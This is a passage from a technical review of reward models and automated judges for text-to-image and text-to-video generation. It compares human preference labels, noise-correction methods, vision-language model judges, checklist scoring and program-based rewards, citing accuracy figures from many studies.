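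More detailed feedback does not always produce a better scorer. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 pictures, each rated for overall satisfaction by nine people. They trained one model directly on the average rating. Other models first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether a picture was distorted or captivating, and then combined them into a score. The model trained directly on the average rating predicted unseen ratings better and needed fewer labels.

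The attribute labels in this experiment came from other AI models, so they may have been wrong. The difference also shrank when people compared pictures that the two kinds of scorer had selected. They preferred the simple scorer's choice in 26% of cases and the detailed scorer's in 25%, and were unsure in the rest.

To find out what had gone wrong, Collins and colleagues invented a standard of quality based on three attributes: whether a picture is photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those attributes did better than one that learned only the overall verdict. Adding more attributes hardly helped, and a model given only irrelevant ones did much worse, so detail is useful when the developer knows which attributes matter.

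Annotators needed about 53 seconds for an overall judgement and 186 seconds to answer all eight questions about image quality. This suggests that a developer could ask a few experts which questions belong on a checklist, as in TASTE's pilot interviews, before paying a larger group to answer them.

### What video adds

Some flaws in a video clip can't be seen in any single frame, such as a face that slowly turns into someone else's or a ball that loses speed before it hits anything. Under the SoliReward guidelines, annotators look for subjects that melt or flicker, implausible acceleration, unrealistic collisions, and water or cloth that behaves strangely. They have to watch the whole clip to judge these, and may have to watch it again if two things happen at once.

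Image scorers can only rate a clip frame by frame. On clips of up to two seconds this works surprisingly well, and PickScore does slightly better than VisionReward. On six-second clips the best of the older scorers reaches 62.5%, compared with 72.1% for VisionReward. The two tests differ in their prompts and generators, so the drop is not purely an effect of length, but longer clips do give a subject more time to change shape.

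VisionReward has a similar but looser limit. Its training clips last at most six seconds and are sampled at four frames per second, so a flicker lasting a tenth of a second can fall between two sampled frames. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough for the longer, more complex videos that newer generators produce.

The video weights also show that ordinary raters give little credit to ambitious clips. Realistic movement has one of the larger weights, 0.439, but questions about whether objects move a lot have a weight of zero, and their answers correlate slightly negatively with people's preferences. This is probably because generators make more visible mistakes when more things move, so people pick the calmer clip.

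Training on such preferences can make a generator's videos more static. When Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, the video generator's score for motion fell from 0.053 to 0.034, and its score for matching the prompt fell slightly. When they kept only pairs in which the preferred clip was at least as good on every dimension of the checklist, motion fell only to 0.042 and the match with the prompt improved. VisionReward itself produced these scores, so they don't show how viewers would judge the clips.

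### Two ways of handling noisy labels

Any large set of votes contains mistakes, and video judgements are especially noisy. Lian and colleagues try to avoid this noise when collecting labels for SoliReward. Annotators passed or failed about 250,000 videos on criteria such as physical plausibility. The method treats every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even when the two came from different prompts, so a clip of a dancer with two normal arms can be paired with a clip of a melting horse.

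Pairing videos across prompts made little difference to the scorer's accuracy. On videos from generators outside the training data, accuracy was 79.5% with this pairing and 79.2% with pairs from the same prompt. Pairing across prompts lets a developer use a video even when it is the only one for its prompt.

The second change Lian and colleagues make is to add pairs of passing videos as ties. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't limit how far apart the scores of two passing videos can drift, so a video with some irrelevant feature can score very high, and a generator may then learn to produce that feature. The penalty for a tie is the average of the penalties for the two possible choices. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The method doesn't use pairs of failed videos as ties because one failure can be much worse than another.

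Including ties raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but made a larger difference to the generator, HunyuanVideo. On an automatic test of how faithfully it depicts people, HunyuanVideo scored 0.843 before training on either reward, 0.869 after training on the reward without ties, and 0.900 after training on the reward with ties. Accuracy on held-out choices is therefore an incomplete measure of a reward model, because two models with almost the same accuracy can have quite different effects on a generator.

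SoliReward scored 80.1% on deformity and physical plausibility in videos from other generators, compared with 71.6% for the next best scorer and 50.8% for VisionReward. The labels in this test followed the same guidelines as SoliReward's training data, which gave it an advantage. VisionReward had a similar advantage on MonetBench, so each model's lead on its own team's test is weak evidence of which is better in general. SoliReward scored 60.3% on whether videos matched their prompts, slightly below the 60.5% scored by VideoPhy, an older scorer.

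Accuracy on deformity and plausibility in videos from other generators rose from 77.7% with a one-billion-parameter backbone to 81.4% with eight billion parameters, but only to 81.7% with fourteen billion. Lian and colleagues suspect that the data has become the limit, though they say eight billion parameters may be enough for the task.

SoliReward's treatment of ties makes sense for defects, because two videos free of deformed limbs are equally good in that respect. Lian and colleagues warn against using ties where one passing video may still be better than another, which is usually the case for pacing or composition. For those qualities, the method would train the scorer to ignore differences that a developer might want an expert to judge.

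Another approach is to correct noisy ratings after collecting them. In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset in which four people rated each video separately on several dimensions. They first selected the videos on which all four gave the same rating or only one person differed, by no more than one point. They trained an "elite scorer" on these "elite samples", used it to rescore the remaining videos, and trained a second model on the combined set.

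Ratings were contested for 28.8% of videos on whether the action matched the prompt and for 42.9% on the quality of motion. Zhai and colleagues describe the correction in two ways. In their method section, the scorer replaces the contested ratings, but in their account of the experiment, they give contested videos different weights and discard those that score low. It's unclear which method produced the results.

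The gains in accuracy were small. With ties excluded, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion. The test set had only about 100 pairs, and these percentages are consistent with 66 pairs remaining after ties were excluded, so the gains amount to two more correct pairs for action and one more for motion. With ties included, accuracy for motion rose from 65.7% to 71.7%, or about six pairs.

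The evidence from training generators is somewhat better. The corrected reward raised the average benchmark score by about one point with each of two reinforcement-learning methods. Part of the accuracy comes from a separate change, which trains the model to predict a distribution of scores on each dimension and penalises it for the distance between the predicted and target probabilities. Without that penalty, accuracy for motion with ties included was 68.3%.

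Zhai and colleagues found that noise in ratings harms training more when the ratings are converted into pairs than when they are used separately. A wrong rating mislabels one video, but it can reverse the order of every pair that includes that video. Pairs built from ratings therefore aren't necessarily as reliable as pairs that a person compared directly.

### Whether agreement amounts to expertise

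Zhai and colleagues write that their scorer approximates "expert-consensus judgments". But a video counts as elite only because four annotators gave it similar ratings, and nobody tested the annotators' knowledge of film.

When annotators' errors are random, combining several less reliable judgements can remove some mistakes and replace a better judgement. In the ImageReward study, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 65.3% of the time, while the annotators' majority choice did so 73.4% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. The majority choice therefore matched a researcher's choice about as often as another researcher's did, although the figures varied widely and the researchers were the study's own authors rather than artists.

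Pooling cannot remove an error that everyone makes. Suppose again that one annotator in ten is a typographer, and that a poster has a flaw only typographers notice. A random group of four has no typographer 66% of the time, and may agree on a rating of 4. It has exactly one 29% of the time, but her knowledge is largely lost whether she gives the poster a 3 or a 2. With a 3, the poster still counts as an elite sample, and the scorer learns from a rating close to 4. With a 2, the poster counts as noisy, and a scorer trained on the agreement of others replaces its ratings.

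The method also trains its scorer on the easier videos and then uses it to correct the ratings of the harder ones. Four people are more likely to agree about a clip with an obvious fault than about one with a subtle fault, so the training data contains few subtle faults. A direct test would give the contested clips to film editors and check whether the corrected scores are closer to their judgement than the original ratings. Zhai and colleagues report no such comparison.

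Some disagreement also reflects differences in taste rather than error, as Castello Branco pointed out. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats it that way and fits personal reward models to 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with each user's own choices as the standard. Keeping only the items people agree on would discard much of the data these models learn from.

Ma and colleagues selected annotators for HPSv3 by testing their agreement with experts. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and an annotator could take part only after matching the reference choices on at least 16 of 20 randomly selected pairs. Someone guessing would have about a 0.6% chance of passing. The artists' judgements, at most 12,000 in total, helped to select the people who labelled a much larger collection, though part of that collection came from Midjourney users who took no such test.

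Accounts differ on how many people judged each HPSv3 pair. Some give one annotator per training pair, while Ma and colleagues, who collected the data, report 9 to 19 and say they trained only on pairs with very high agreement. Checking annotators against artists' choices is a cheap way to use artists, and it gives the annotators' consensus a better claim to expertise than Zhai and colleagues' selection does. But the artists agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, and matching their usual choice is weak evidence of an annotator's judgement on the pairs that divided them.

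## Vision-language models as judges

HPSv3 and VisionReward were both made by training a vision-language model further on human judgements. A developer can also skip that training and tell a general model what to look for. Such a model can already recognise objects, read lettering and follow instructions, so it can give a verdict on almost any picture. If these verdicts matched those of capable people, developers would need people only to check the judge occasionally. The fourth premise of the argument for a limit, that substitutes fall short, would then be false.

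### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In pairwise judging, the model receives the prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. The answer has the same form as a human preference pair, so a developer can use it directly to fit a reward model or run direct preference optimisation. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since ranking eight pictures by comparing every pair takes 28.

A judge can also favour an output because of where it appears in the order, which is called position bias. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the outputs the second time, as *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) does in its test of judges. Suppose a judge recognises the better picture in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the better picture always came first, this judge would appear to be right every time. With both orders, it is right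 twice on 60% of the pairs and once on the other 40%, so its accuracy is 80%. A developer collecting training pairs can be stricter and keep only the pairs on which both verdicts favour the same output.

In scoring, the model rates one output at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Eight pictures need only eight ratings, and the order of the pictures can't affect them. But a five-point scale is coarse, so all eight pictures may get a 4. Group relative policy optimisation learns from differences between scores, so the generator would then learn nothing from that prompt.

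In checklist judging, the model answers yes/no questions about one output, and the score is the share of favourable answers. VisionReward uses one checklist for all images. A general language model can instead write new questions for each prompt, so the checklist can cover every detail the user asked for.

### One prompt as a checklist

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, developed a method for writing such questions. They noticed that a model could answer "no" to "is there a motorcycle?" and then "yes" to "is the motorcycle blue?" about the same picture. In their method, a language model first lists the smallest facts in the prompt, such as an object, its colour or its position relative to something else. It then turns each fact into one question and records which questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes. Each question should cover a single fact,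 so that a "no" has only one meaning, and no fact should appear twice, because it would count double.

Given the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by two doors with chipped paint, and a sign that says CLOSED", a generator might draw a blue bicycle beside two doors with chipped paint and a sign that reads "CLOSD". The table shows the answers a model might give if it treated every question separately, and those after applying the dependencies.

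| Question | Depends on | Asked separately | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a motorcycle? | none | no | no |
| 2. Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 | yes | no |
| 3. Are there doors? | none | yes | yes |
| 4. Are there exactly two doors? | 3 | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 3 | yes | yes |
| 6. Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | 1 and 3 | yes | no |
| 7. Is there a sign? | none | yes | yes |
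| 8. Does the sign say "CLOSED"? | 7 | no | no |

When the questions are asked separately, the picture scores 6/8, or 0.75. With dependencies, it scores 4/8, or 0.50, because it gets no credit for the colour and position of a missing motorcycle.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 310 long prompts that users had typed into Arena. The prompts average about 430 words and 30 questions. The eleven generators tested passed between 52.3% and 85.5% of the questions, whereas their scores on an older benchmark with simpler prompts ranged from 89% to 97%.

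To check the judges, one person answered 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that is easier to run during training, on 91.9%. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a weaker generator than those in the benchmark, so their faults may have been easier to spot.

Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. When Ban and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 for this step, every generator's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The fraction of questions passed is therefore useful mainly for comparing outputs judged on the same list of questions.

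Popular generators aren't always the most faithful to the prompt. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in Arena's public votes but fourth of the eleven generators on the checklist, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th in the votes and tenth on the checklist. Ban and colleagues call the public ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness. That is fair for the middle of the table, but the three most faithful generators were also the three most popular of the eleven, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.64.

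A checklist like this doesn't measure whether the motorcycle looks good, so Arena's researchers combine it with a reward trained on votes when they train a generator.

### Machine verdicts in place of human labels

Developers can replace human annotators with a judge by recording its verdicts in place of people's. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for video in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*. They gathered four videos for each of 14,000 prompts, mostly from generators but with some real footage. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, rated every video from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt and for its quality. They derived 135,000 preferences from these ratings to form a dataset called VideoPrefer. The largest human-labelled set they could list at the time had about 45,000 preferences.

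Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on part of an existing collection of human judgements before relying on it. It matched people 69.65% of the time, and they considered it reliable because earlier studies had reported about 70% agreement between qualified human annotators. The comparison is loose because the 70% comes from different collections with different material. The test also covered only how well the videos matched their prompts, although half of GPT-4V's ratings were of video quality.

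The labels were still useful for training. Wu and colleagues built a reward model, VideoRM, by adding layers to HPSv2 that combine information across frames. After training on GPT-4V's labels alone, it predicted human choices 66.4% of the time, averaged over three test sets. The same design reached 65.8% after training on human labels and 67.5% after training on both. HPSv2, which scores each frame separately, reached 59.3%. Training on machine labels thus worked about as well as training on human ones, though there were 135,000 machine labels and at most about 92,000 human ones.

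People also preferred VideoRM's selections. ModelScopeT2V, an early open generator, produced 32 videos for each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked its top three per prompt. Five annotators compared the selections, and VideoRM's won about 65% of the time against HPSv2's and 62% against PickScore's. Many of the differences between those videos were probably obvious, so the result is weak evidence about the finer distinctions needed to judge later generators.

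Researchers have since moved from bare scores towards judges that also explain their scores, as *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Early video scorers based on vision-language models, such as VideoReward and UnifiedReward, mainly produced scores. VideoScore2 also writes an assessment of several aspects of a video, but it depends on costly human supervision. UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its criteria to each input, but it only compares pairs and doesn't rate single videos.

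### Checking before scoring

Having a model explain its score doesn't make the score reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may miss a brief action when it assesses a whole video at once, and that its stated reasons may only justify a score it would have given anyway. It may also penalise the same fault several times. For example, a melting arm could count as a departure from the prompt, a breach of physics and a visual defect.

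Their method establishes the facts before it produces a score. To measure how well a video follows its prompt, a language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A vision-language model answers them from frames of the video and briefly states the evidence. Anything it cannot verify counts as missing. The score is then

s = (m1·z1 + m2·z2 + … + mN·zN) / (m1 + m2 + … + mN)

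where m is a question's importance and z is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog (importance 5) that catches a frisbee (4), and the frisbee should be red (1). A dog catching a blue frisbee scores 9/10, while a dog ignoring a red one scores 6/10.

The prompt is less help in judging physical plausibility, because people don't specify details such as a table keeping its four legs. To judge this dimension, which Zhang and colleagues call world coherence, a vision-language model first lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt. A language model then writes questions about each of them, using the prompt only to avoid penalising intended fantasy, such as a flying horse. Another vision-language model answers the questions, again without seeing the prompt. The method calculates the share of answers that report no fault for each object or action, then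 averages these shares, so a crowded street scene doesn't lose marks just because it raises more questions.

For perceptual quality, the judge uses one list of defects, including blur and flicker, for every video and gives the score directly.

Running several large models on every video is expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the procedure once on 29,348 videos, turned the results into 88,044 written assessments with scores, and trained two models of about eight billion parameters to produce such assessments directly. When the trained models judge a new video, they imitate verdicts that came from a checklist without going through one themselves.

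On 250 videos that people had rated from 1 to 5, this training cut the average error of Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.33 points to 0.78. The full procedure that the model was trained to imitate had an error of 0.73, which is only slightly lower. The largest gain was in world coherence, where the error fell from 1.79 to 0.86, compared with 1.66 for GPT-5. A judge that gave every video a 3 would have done better than GPT-5 there, with an error of at most about 1.6, because no single rating applied to more than 30.4% of the videos.

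Reinforcement learning depends more on the order of the scores than on their level, and FIRM-Video orders videos about as well as the largest general models. Its rank correlation with people's ratings of world coherence was 0.53, compared with 0.29 for the same model before training, 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The large general models did, however, use the scale differently from the human raters.

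FIRM-Video also had an advantage because the raters in its test followed the same definitions used to build its training data. On MJ-Bench-Video, a preference test by other researchers, its two versions scored 27.8% and 31.1% overall, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33.1%. All three scores are low partly because a correctly predicted tie earned only half a point.

Zhang and colleagues used the Qwen-based version to choose the best of eight videos, testing it with three generators. The chosen videos scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than randomly chosen ones on VBench, an automatic benchmark. Gains were much larger on some narrow questions, such as whether a video showed several requested objects together, where LaVie's score rose from 37.7 to 59.0. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a generator on the judge's scores, which would be a harder test because of reward hacking.

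### How often judges agree with people

Many developers rely on judges that nobody has tested thoroughly, according to *MJ-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of judges for image generation. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, a more recent test from Meta, Hu and colleagues collected pairs of pictures from generators such as GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4 and had nine vision-language models judge each pair in both orders. They discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, hired through Surge at $85 an hour, then compared each remaining pair without knowing which generator had made which picture. Hu and colleagues also dropped pairs that strongly divided the annotators or left them undecided, and kept 1,000 pairs for image generation.

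The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the annotators' majority choice.

| Judge | Pictures from different generators | Both pictures from one generator | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0 | 59.1 | 64.1 |

The annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on these pairs, 21 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score. The gap would probably be smaller on unselected pairs, because removing pairs on which the models agreed made the test harder for judges, and removing pairs on which people disagreed made it easier for people. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

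Every judge did worse when both pictures came from one generator. As with MonetBench, the lower figure better indicates how useful a judge would be in post-training. Asking a judge the same question several times barely helps. Across the benchmark's four tasks, which also include image editing, a majority vote over nine attempts raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models in that experiment by about one percentage point and did not improve Qwen3-VL's. Most of the errors therefore recur across attempts, so averaging won't remove them.

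Even so, the best general models now predict these choices better than scorers trained on human preferences. Among those scorers, HPSv3 reached 60.2%, PickScore 58.6% and ImageReward 54.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers learned from the outputs of earlier generators and judge newer ones poorly. Preference data still helps a model of a given size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% without training as a judge, no better than guessing, while UnifiedReward, built on the same model with preference training, scored 59.8%.

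A judge with 70% accuracy can already improve results. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight images from the open generator FLUX, the score on a prompt-following benchmark rose from 73% to 79%.

Two judges can prefer the same picture for different reasons. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures from 14 open generators. They rated each pair overall and on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Five general models from 2024 did the same task. The best of them, GPT-4o, gave overall ratings that correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50.

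Parthasarathy and colleagues overstate this result by calling it good alignment. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.18, so its exact ratings matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is individual taste, because only one person rated each pair.

People's overall ratings were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were closely related to that attribute. The two sets of ratings agree when one picture is both more complete and more attractive. They can diverge when including every object makes the composition worse, and training a generator on such a judge's ratings may then favour the crowded picture.

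### Which questions judges answer well

Vision-language models are most reliable when judging whether something visible is present. In 2023, Cho and colleagues compared answers from Google's vision-language model PaLI with people's. They matched on 83% of questions about whole objects and 84% of those about colour, but only 67% about counts, 21% about style and 14% about lettering. PaLI almost always accepted the lettering if the picture contained any text. These errors made generators look much better than they were. On prompts written by real users, PaLI judged that pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed 90% of the questions, while people judged that they passed 47%.

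Recent models have largely overcome the trouble with counting. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 88% for the best of the five human evaluators. The top models also beat that evaluator overall, and the next table breaks down this result. Authenticity covers whether a picture is real and physically credible, and responsibility covers harmful or unfair content. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

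| Subject of the questions | Best human evaluator | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the picture contains | 80.6 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 26.7 |
| Authenticity | 72.9 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 48.1 |
| Responsibility | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 40.3 |
| Visual quality | 66.3 | 60.3 | 75.3 | 35.1 |
| Aesthetics (part of visual quality) | 67.0 | 50.5 | 73.6 | 48.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among the 23 models on content and authenticity but 17th on visual quality. It did barely better than guessing on aesthetics, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than guessing. Judging by the percentages, there were only 91 aesthetic questions, so each figure could easily be off by five points, but the gap between these models and Qwen3-VL-32B is too large to be explained by chance alone.

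Qwen's result shows that not all vision-language models fail at aesthetics. Zhao and colleagues also raised the score of another open model, Ovis2.5-9B, from 71.4% to 80.2% on these questions by training it on a separate part of the benchmark. The model may have learned to recognise more in the images, or only to apply the standards of the fifteen annotators who wrote the questions and answers.

Zhao and colleagues also let judges trained on the benchmark direct two image editors over several rounds, naming faults for the editor to fix. The results were worse on all six measures of visual quality than a single edit without a judge. In later rounds, one editor's pictures contained blocks of colour and the other's were speckled. The judges' accuracy at answering questions about visual quality did not enable them to improve it.

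Judges also tend to miss the difference between what a picture shows and what it was supposed to show. When the two differed, the models' average accuracy was about 10 points lower, and about 89% of their wrong answers matched the intended content. They had not seen the prompt, so they may have been relying on what such pictures usually contain. The question format also partly explains the 89%, because more than a third of the benchmark's questions are yes-or-no, and when the picture shows a mistake, a wrong answer to one of these has to match the intended content.

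People judge anatomy more accurately than models do. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered pictures of a digital human body, half with normal joint positions and half with impossible ones. A person classified 78.2% of the pictures correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 52.0% and GPT-4o 51.6%. A smaller model trained on such pictures reached 57.6%. The general models often rejected normal poses such as running or kicking a ball. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable estimates, but their classifications did not improve. Newer models may be better, since Gemini 3 Pro came within two points of the best human evaluator on structural faults in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

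For some questions, there is no dependable human answer to test a judge against. Cho and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether a painting was "highly detailed", and that an average rater may not know what counts as the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. An animator could settle many questions like the one about Studio Ghibli. In TASTE, Zhu and colleagues similarly used working designers to set a professional standard for testing vision-language judges.

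## Rewards that need few or no new human labels

Vision-language judges spare developers much of the labelling, but someone still has to check their ratings against people's. A program can measure some parts of quality without anyone's opinion. Developers can also reuse judgements that people have already made, such as a photographer's choice of which picture to publish.

### Checking objects and letters by program

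*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the check that Flow-GRPO later used as a reward for counts, colours and positions. Its 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a purple bear", are made from templates and use object names from COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. A detector trained on those photographs outlines each object in the generated picture. GenEval then counts the outlines and compares the centres of two objects to decide whether one is above or to the left of the other. To check colour, it cuts the object out, places it on a grey background and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour name. On 1,200 pictures, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators.

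The benchmark only passes or fails a picture, whereas a reward can give partial credit. In the version that *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) describes, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if their colour or position is also right. For lettering, a text-recognition program reads the picture, and the reward is

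r = max(1 − Ne / Nref, 0)

Here Nref is the length of the requested text, and Ne is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn what the program read into the requested text. A sign that reads "CLOSD" instead of "CLOSED" scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

Such checks can teach a generator things it could hardly do before, but they can also make it more reliable at things it could already do. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the version that Flow-GRPO had trained on the GenEval reward, making 32 pictures per prompt with each. The original could already draw single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, but not reliably. In these categories, one picture from the trained model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. Except on spatial relations,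 using the same check to pick the best of eight pictures from the original would have recovered about 90% of the gain.

Spatial relations were different. For 31 of the 100 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella", the original model failed all 32 attempts. After training in which no person judged any picture, the model got those 31 right 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu argue that the original model failed to follow the relation word in many prompts for the same reason, so rewarding successes on easier prompts also improved results on the harder ones.

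### When the detector falls behind the generator

The detector has stayed the same since 2023 while generators have changed. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each picture that eight generators made for GenEval's prompts. The table shows, for six of those generators, the percentage of pictures that matched the prompt according to the program and according to the people.

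| Generator | GenEval's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The program ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rank it first. One cause is that the detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. The detector mistook a dining table drawn by Bagel for a bench, so the program marked the picture wrong. When a language model expanded the prompts before generation, the four newest generators scored 94.8% to 96.7% as judged by people, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement.

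*EPIC* (2026) provides similar evidence. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 pictures it checked that GenEval's program had rejected. The audit relied on another model rather than people. It also covered only rejected pictures, so it doesn't show how often the program accepts a wrong one.

This drift makes good generators look worse than they are in a benchmark, and in training it can also change what they draw. When Zhang and Liu asked for "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy, which failed because the detector has a separate category for teddy bears. The Flow-GRPO model, trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the original, still drew toys. A version trained without the penalty drew the animal that the detector expected, but its pictures shared one pale style.

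High scores on this reward therefore need careful interpretation. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later method brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 97% on GenEval, far above the 75% scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Some of that lead probably comes from drawing objects the way the detector recognises them.

Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with a vision-language model that answers a separate question about each object, attribute and relation. They found that when such a model answers a single question about the whole prompt, it becomes less accurate at judging output from generators released after it. Separate questions reduced this decline, but they don't expect any fixed judge to stay accurate indefinitely, so someone has to compare its answers with people's judgements periodically. Ordinary annotators can provide those judgements,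 because recognising an object such as a dining table takes no professional training.

Text recognition has the opposite fault of accepting bad pictures. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that recognition programs and vision-language models read malformed letters as correct ones and skip blurred ones, which raises the reward. The remedy needed many human labels, with annotators marking malformed characters in about 560,000 text regions and 131,000 whole images. The team also made artificial examples by deleting, swapping and inserting strokes in Chinese characters, because there are too many characters for people to label every possible defect.

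A recogniser trained on this material flags malformed characters, and half of the TextPecker reward depends on the share it flags. The formula multiplies that share by five, so one flagged character in twenty lowers this half of the reward from 1 to 0.75. Training Qwen-Image on the reward improved the accuracy of its Chinese text by 8.7% and the structure of the characters by 4%. TextPecker was also used to measure these gains, so they may partly reflect the generator learning to score well on TextPecker rather than to render text better.

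A text-recognition reward does not train a generator to improve its typography, because even a perfect recogniser would give full marks to a correctly spelled poster in an ugly typeface. In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), training on this reward alone raised text accuracy from 35% to 85% in one generator and from 49% to 89% in another. An automatic aesthetic score fell slightly in both, from 5.54 to 5.51 and from 5.47 to 5.40.

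### A reward from how well a model can recite the prompt

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, get a reward from a vision-language model without asking for its verdict. The model is frozen, meaning that training never changes it. It receives the picture x and a request q, "Describe this image in detail." The method then calculates how likely the model would be to write the original prompt as its description. If the prompt consists of N tokens (words or parts of words) c1 to cN, the reward is

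R = (1/N) · [log p(c1 | x, q) + log p(c2 | c1, x, q) + … + log p(cN | c1, …, cN−1, x, q)]

Each term is the log probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the picture, the request and the earlier tokens. The reward is never above zero, and rises toward zero as the picture makes the prompt easier to predict.

Suppose the prompt is "a red kite over a grey sea" and each of its seven words is one token. The model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 when the kite in the picture is red and 0.1 when it is blue, and the probabilities of the other words don't change. The reward is then (log 0.8 − log 0.1)/7, or about 0.30, higher for the red kite than for the blue one. Because every token has the same weight, the same mistake in a prompt of 300 tokens would lower the reward by less than 0.01, however much the user cared about the colour.

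The training prompts were descriptions of about 100,000 pictures, written by Qwen3-VL-32B, which also supplied the reward. Gemini 3 Flash then compared outputs from before and after training on 2,000 further descriptions. It rated the trained version of Z-Image, an open generator, better in 61.5% of cases and the original better in 34.7%. For Qwen-Image-2512, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%. Z-Image's score on GenEval rose from 75% to 82% and Qwen-Image-2512's from 74% to 79%, although neither generator had trained on it. All these measurements are automatic, and the 2,000 descriptions came from the same source as the training prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain people would notice.

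When the same vision-language model instead gave each picture an ordinary rating, training on those ratings made Z-Image slightly worse, with 28.0% wins and 31.3% losses against the original. The model had often given every picture in a group the same rating, which tends to happen with coarse scales. A judge's poor results as a reward may therefore come partly from how a developer questions it. The reward also worked better with a larger model. Wins exceeded losses by 18.3 points with the eight-billion-parameter version and by 26.8 with the 32-billion one, so the reward should improve as open models do, without new labels.

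Liu, He and colleagues also adapted the method to e-commerce posters by asking the model for the text in the picture. The share of posters with every character correct, as assessed by another Qwen model, rose from 68% to 75%. The researchers warn that the reward may not work where the vision-language model lacks expertise, such as in photographic aesthetics or subtle lettering errors. The formula itself is also a limit, because a dull picture and a striking one can fit a description equally well and would then score about the same. An art director's judgement would affect the score only where it was written into the prompt.

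### Photographs as the preferred examples

When both generated pictures in a preference pair are bad, the label records only which one is less bad. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead use a professional photograph as the preferred picture. They make the rejected picture by having Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly weak generator, redraw the most eye-catching region of the photograph. The redrawn copy is almost always worse, so nobody has to compare the two.

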